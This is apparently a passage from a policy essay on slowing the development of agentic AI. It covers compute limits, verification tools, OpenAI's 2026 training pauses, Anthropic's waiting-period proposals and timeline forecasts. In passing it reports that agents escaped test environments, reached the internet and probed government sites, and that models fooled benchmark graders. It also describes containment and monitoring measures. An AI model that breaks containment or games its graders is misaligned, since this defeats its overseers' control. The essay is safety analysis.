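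Existing law mostly does not address the use of AI to build more agentic successors. By Aguirre's account, the European Union's AI Act restricts the deployment of dangerous systems in Europe but does little to prevent their development, so it would hardly affect an AI researcher that a company used only in-house. A 2023 US order, since rescinded, required companies to register training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic called the same figure a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Such a threshold is based on the size of the run, regardless of whether people or AI agents designed it.

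### Tools that could help the ban hold

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that people should speed up the uses of AI that reduce risk, for example by collecting training data for them or writing benchmarks. One group can do this alone, while delaying a dangerous use often requires everyone's agreement. A few months' lead could be enough if it means a protective tool arrives before the danger.

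Checking training runs is the most direct use. Aguirre describes chips that could produce cryptographic proof of which code, data and amount of computing went into a model. The amount of computing alone wouldn't distinguish a tool from an agent, but the data might. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on about 85,000 agent tasks, for example, and an inspector who saw them would probably recognize that the model wasn't a pure predictor. Companies don't want rivals to see the details of their training runs, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest AI inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak. The inspector might read everything and report only whether the run complied. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the inspector, and that the model under inspection couldn't fool it, as leading models fooled many of the graders in the audit of agent benchmarks.

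Forecasting could help governments that disagree about how close dangerous systems are. If they all trusted a forecaster because of its record, they would at least negotiate from the same estimate. The forecaster could also predict how much a given amount of computing will achieve in two years, which an agency would need to know to set the limit.

A negotiating tool could use facts that each side wants to hide from the other. Suppose one government will accept at most 12 inspections a year and the other insists on at least 8. Each enters its limit in confidence, and the tool announces a random number between the two, so neither government learns the other's exact limit. If the limits don't overlap, the tool reports only that no agreement is possible. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) judges such tools peripheral to core AI progress, so work on them should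 do little to speed up the development of strong agents.

Most of this is still unbuilt.

| Task | What exists in late 2026 | What people have only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor computing centres | Public data on data centres and chip sales | Chips that report their location and use to a regulator |
| Check a training run | Figures that companies choose to publish | Cryptographic proof of the run; AI inspectors |
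| Track automated research | Anthropic's voluntary measures; METR's 11-week examination | Outside evaluators based in every leading company |
| Forecast | Forecasting sites such as Metaculus | AI forecasters that rival governments trust |
| Negotiate | General models that can mediate a dispute | Tools that handle governments' secrets |

The public data come from Epoch AI, the research group that produces the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations. Anthropic's figures are closer than training-run size to what a law on automated research would need, but so far they depend on the company's willingness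 to publish them.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that a small group could use coordination tools to seize power or make threats it can't withdraw. They also imagine AI systems with the authority to enforce parts of a treaty. Such a system would probably be autonomous, general and expert, and so belong to the class Aguirre wants to ban.

### A permitted tool that writes a forbidden agent

Any good general model can write a scaffold, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's entire search for a better coding agent cost about $22,000. A limit on large training runs would not catch such a search. Aguirre can reply that a strong agent takes more than a scaffold, and that training one would require enough chips for a regulator to notice. This reply holds only if strong agents need very large training runs.

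Aguirre also defines tools strictly. A system counts as passive, and so avoids strict liability, only if it has very little ability to act "even under modest modification". A scaffold is a modest modification, so on that reading almost no capable general model is passive, including Bengio's predictor if someone copied it without its guardrail. Yet Aguirre lists smart, general oracles among the things people should go on building. He suggests limiting their ability to plan, or designing them to avoid questions about what to do. Either change would make them harder to turn into agents, but also much less useful to the director of the cancer institute, who wanted a plan.

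Open-weight models make this worse because a user can train the reluctance out of them. Aguirre assumes people will remove any safeguard they can, and he would not exempt these models.

### Kaplan's figures

Better algorithms let developers train an equally good model with fewer operations, so a fixed limit on operations becomes less restrictive over time. Aguirre cites an estimate that the computing needed for the same image recognition performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, it falls tenfold in two and a half years. He admits that a limit wouldn't stay useful for long if the efficiency of the most capable systems improved as fast.

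In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than a tenth of Aguirre's limit. By his conversion, about 100 of Nvidia's B200 chips, worth $5 million, could do 10²⁵ operations in around four months, so 10²⁶ would take 1,000 chips worth $50 million in the same time. A cluster that size is much easier to hide than one of 100,000 chips.

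In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying computing power, and pointed out that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest models could still have used more, because the claim covers only "most" models. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶, and guesses that newer methods would cut this to about 10²⁶. If so, a limit somewhat below 10²⁶ would still keep developers from training a model that strong, though perhaps not for long.

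Aguirre's plan allows an international agency to lower the limit as algorithms improve. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOPs would forbid training another GPT-4, which took about twice that. Even using 10²⁵ as a threshold for oversight, which Anthropic has proposed since June 2026, has met resistance. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former White House adviser, objects that it would burden smaller developers and favour rich ones. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects the threshold to affect Anthropic more than most because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

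A regulator could instead limit the computing that companies spend on research, since new algorithms also need testing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If agents increase labour tenfold and computing stays the same, progress is about 3.5 times as fast. If a regulator also cuts research computing to a tenth, progress is only about 1.3 times as fast. The exponents are uncertain, but in any model of this kind, scarce computing limits progress even when AI labour is very abundant.

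Small experiments may also fail to reveal the best ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A hidden project with few chips would gain little from such a method and might never notice it.

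Kaplan was responding to another proposal, that companies pace themselves by pretraining loss. Pretraining loss would be a poor basis for a ban on agents because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Aguirre's limit avoids this problem by counting all training.

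Kaplan would combine measures of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the development work AI does. These measures track the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but they are harder to establish. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

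### What people would give up

The remaining objection is that agents are too valuable to give up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved from biology to AI because he thought it would be the most effective way to speed up medical research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, as well as whether they build it.

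Aguirre replies that tools can provide nearly everything people want from AI. He accepts that cures would take longer, but people could still build agents once they knew how to do so safely, whereas a disaster might be impossible to undo. In medicine the delay might be modest. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, eight of them in trials that AI can't shorten. Tools that halve the other two years would cut the total to nine years, and agents that do that work ten times as fast would cut it to 8.2.

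AI research would lose much more from a ban. Engineers at Anthropic began producing more code only once they had agents. Supporters of a ban would welcome the loss, since slowing AI research is one of their aims, but the companies that would have to accept it have built their work around agents.

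## The pauses of 2026 and the time they buy

OpenAI voluntarily stopped part of its most advanced training twice in 2026, each time after its agents had got past the limits of a test or training environment and reached the internet. These pauses are the closest thing so far to a test of premise 4, because a leading developer held back its own strongest agents. Both pauses were short, and OpenAI continued some research during them.

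The first pause began on 20 July, when OpenAI shut down the service in which models ran code during training. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. According to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while researchers used smaller runs to check the safeguards and the model's behaviour.

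Other research resumed under the new controls, and the company moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first. Between 20 July and 6 August, it ran some experiments on Astra-class models, which were then unreleased. Most of the computing for these experiments went to testing the safety and security improvements.

OpenAI also changed its monitoring. Before July, it monitored the runs it thought riskiest but not every run that used tools. Now detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of running the monitored models.

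The second pause began in late September and ended on 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that it covered training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

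Since then, frontier training has run without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. During the second pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. It acknowledged that such documents can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI continued to train agents after the pauses, but more carefully.

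### Where the computing power went

On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. The company restricted Astra to its most secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other classes rose 17.2 per cent. OpenAI calculates that this rise offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

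These percentages also give the relative sizes of the two groups. If Astra-class models had 100 units of computing before the restriction, they lost 59.2, and the other classes gained 85 per cent of that, or about 50. Since that was a 17.2 per cent rise, the other classes must have started with about 293. The total therefore fell by only about 2 per cent, from 393 units to 384.

OpenAI thinks its researchers switched to models they were still allowed to use, and some researchers reported doing so. The figures cover one week of reinforcement learning at one company, and part of the rise might have happened anyway. But researchers are likely to switch models when chips are expensive and they have more ideas than they can test.

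The restriction still served its immediate purpose of keeping a possibly dangerous model in a more secure place. It probably also slowed work on Astra, but it did very little to slow AI research in general. Researchers who spend a month improving environments and graders on a weaker model can use them on the stronger one when the restriction ends. The result would be better if the freed chips went to safety research, but OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the extra computing did. The company suggests that debates about pacing should cover what happens to the computing power that a restriction frees.

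### Proposals to slow down together

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the first incident, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

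OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying that research might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* argues for starting early because pacing requires cooperation between companies and eventually between governments, and without preparation they may fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

It is hard for a laboratory to hold back on its own because the laboratories face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. In a similar example from Conitzer, two developers both start, although each would be better off if neither did.

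In June, Anthropic said it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

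The company admits that this is harder than most arms control. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, they use general-purpose equipment, and a developer that secretly continues training could take the lead. Past verification systems took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal an extremely complex arms control process.

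Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would achieve much less, because it would mainly change who is in front. If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone might be less safe. This is a reasonable argument against one company pausing for years, but OpenAI's pauses show that a leader can stop some work for a week or two and remain a leader. Anthropic's conditions also let it continue indefinitely if nobody builds the verification system, although it has promised to help build one.

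Governments have taken only small steps towards such a system. In September, President Trump and President Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers, and Amodei welcomed an incident hotline between the two countries. But according to Condon, Trump also told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### A wait before each model helps build the next

Dario Amodei opposes a general pause. He thinks it is infeasible, would sacrifice great benefits and might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November he proposed requiring companies that finish a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Under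 this proposal, a government agency could make the wait much longer.

Research wouldn't stop during the wait, since the company could keep using its previous model. The wording also seems to let the new model work on safety in that time. In principle, this would give safety research a head start with each new model, but the line between safety and capabilities work would be hard to enforce. A better grader, for example, can both discourage cheating and make an agent more capable.

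Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed training its next model, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

Two analyses used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much time these measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, welcomed the wait but found it much too short. The other analysis is Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence.

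| Milestone | Delay from Amodei's wait | Delay from a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 months | About 2 weeks |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 3.5 to 5 months | About 4 weeks |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days, for a 60-day wait | 37 days |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same model and so share any faults it has. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large. He assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous. A company might instead release many slightly better models and argue that none was significantly more capable.

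A simpler calculation shows why a wait costs less time than its length suggests. Suppose a new model would make research k times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of w days, the old model does work that the new one could have done in w/k days, so the time lost is

w × (1 − 1/k)

With a 60-day wait and k of 1.5, the company loses 20 days. Over six such models in a row, it would lose 120 days, roughly the delay that Gould and Bostock found, though these numbers are only illustrative. If k were 4, it would lose 45 days per wait. The wait therefore slows research most when a new model is a large advance, which is also when people have the most reason to want extra time.

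Delaying a single training run matters less, because researchers can keep improving their methods before the run starts. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's delay, which he puts at six weeks, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei had hoped pacing would add a year or two. Gould and Bostock point out that his current proposals fall well short, since 126 days is about a third of a year. Lifland thinks even two years would be too little to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. He also prefers limits on the computing power used for AI research to rules that block particular models. OpenAI's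 August figures support this preference, because researchers can't get around a limit on total computing by switching models.

Lifland's case for a longer slowdown depends on how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rarely mentions international agreement in the November essay. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without really arguing for it. A few months at the right moment could be very valuable if Amodei is right, but would be a small part of what people need if Lifland is.

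In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf objected to who made the September proposal. He agreed that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubted that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's later proposal partly addresses this objection by giving a government agency power over the wait, but Anthropic still decides how its voluntary version works.

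### Whether better tools make the time more useful

A few months could be much more useful if AI does a large share of the safety research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this approach "AI for AI safety". He hopes for a period when AI systems can greatly speed up safety work but can't yet overpower people. Tools might then improve how agents are trained and monitored, measure their risks, and help governments agree on limits before anyone builds an agent that makes these measures necessary.

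OpenAI gives a similar reason for building an automated AI researcher, which could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous agents. Anthropic's agents succeeded in researching how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which is encouraging, though the result did not transfer cleanly to larger models. OpenAI warns that safety may not keep pace with capabilities and that stronger systems can be harder to monitor. Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped the industry would slow down.

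The main difficulty is that the same tools also speed up capabilities research, where success is often easier to score. A coding agent can measure within minutes whether a program runs faster, but nobody can determine that quickly whether a supervision method will work on a system more capable than any that exists. More tools without any restriction on their use could therefore leave safety research further behind.

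The window may also make the eventual agents more dangerous. Without it, an early agent with goals of its own might plan poorly and have little influence, and people could learn from its failures while it was still weak. But if excellent planning and forecasting tools already exist, the first such agent can use them immediately. This is sometimes called a planning overhang, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which powerful chips accumulate before anyone has the software to exploit them.

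The agent may gain more from these tools than people do. Suppose a person scores 10 at planning and a new agent scores 3 on its own, and each uses a planning tool whenever it scores higher than they do. If the tool improves from 8 to 11, the person's score rises from 10 to 11, while the agent's rises from 8 to 11. On this view, safety research that only makes tools more reliable could make matters worse. One drastic conclusion is that people should build agents sooner and improve tools more slowly, so that the first agents have weaker tools to use.

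The overhang argument is strongest if tools and agents are separate technologies and agents arrive late. In practice, developers have built weak agents from the same models that answer questions, so agents and tools have improved together. The agents behind OpenAI's first pause were weak by this standard, and their misconduct led the company to strengthen its safeguards before stronger agents arrived. If the overhang argument held, people would be likely to miss this sort of early warning.

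An overhang could still develop under a long ban on agents that let tools keep improving, such as the one Aguirre proposes. If one developer then broke the ban, its agent would start with tools that had improved for years. This risk is a reason to make the ban hard to break, and perhaps to slow the most capable tools. It is a weaker reason to build agents sooner, because that would leave less time for tools to potentially help make agents safe. Safety work that applies directly to agents, such as containment and monitoring, largely avoids the problem because it doesn't mainly produce better planners for agents to use.

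### Seventy-five days of safety research

The value of a wait depends on how much tools speed up safety research and how soon a rival catches up. Suppose a developer waits 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, and assume for simplicity that this delays its next model by the full 75 days. If tools triple the pace of safety research, people get 225 days' worth of work at the old pace, compared with 75 if tools don't help.

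Now suppose that a rival is 60 days behind and doesn't wait. On day 60 the rival has an equally good model and can start using it to build a successor. The remaining 15 days of the first developer's wait no longer postpone the first successor that anyone builds, so only the first 60 count. If each day of safety work is worth m days at the old pace, the wait lasts w days and the rival is g days behind, the extra research before the next step is

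m × the smaller of w and g

| Effect of tools on safety research | No close rival, or the rival also waits | Rival 60 days behind doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Triple the pace of all of it | 225 days' worth | 180 days' worth |
| Triple the pace of half of it | 112 | 90 |
| No effect | 75 | 60 |

The middle row applies Amdahl's law. If half the original time is spent on work that tools can't speed up, such as long experiments or human review, tripling the speed of the rest makes the whole only 1.5 times as fast.

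A longer wait by the leader alone would add nothing in the second column, because the rival would still start on day 60. Persuading the rival to wait too would add 45 days' worth of research if tools triple the pace. Open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones, so a leader may be able to wait 75 days without losing its lead over them. Its nearest commercial competitor may be much closer behind.

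These figures are upper estimates for a single wait, because research with the older model continues and the real delay may be well under 75 days. They also reflect only the quantity of safety research. If making a strong agent safe would take five years at the old pace, even the best case in the table covers about an eighth of the work.

### How soon the time may run out

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said there was a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The AI Futures Project's forecasts from 10 November, published in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, are shorter. All the forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that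 AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They had previously forecast much later dates. Even the member who expected automated researchers soonest had given only even odds that they would arrive before 2029. Such a large change in one update shows how uncertain these dates are. The main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, and nostalgebraist's objection to METR's work shows how easily people can disagree about the cause of such a speedup.

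If the November forecasts are right and the automated researchers arrive at the end of 2027, people had less than 14 months left when the forecasts came out. Lifland expects Amodei's wait to cause a two-month delay, which would lengthen that time by about a seventh. But the forecasts are about ability, and the time runs out when someone builds a strongly agentic system. That could happen later, because a system that outperformed every human researcher might still pursue only the goals people gave it and stop when told to. It could also happen sooner, if someone built a less capable system with persistent goals of its own.
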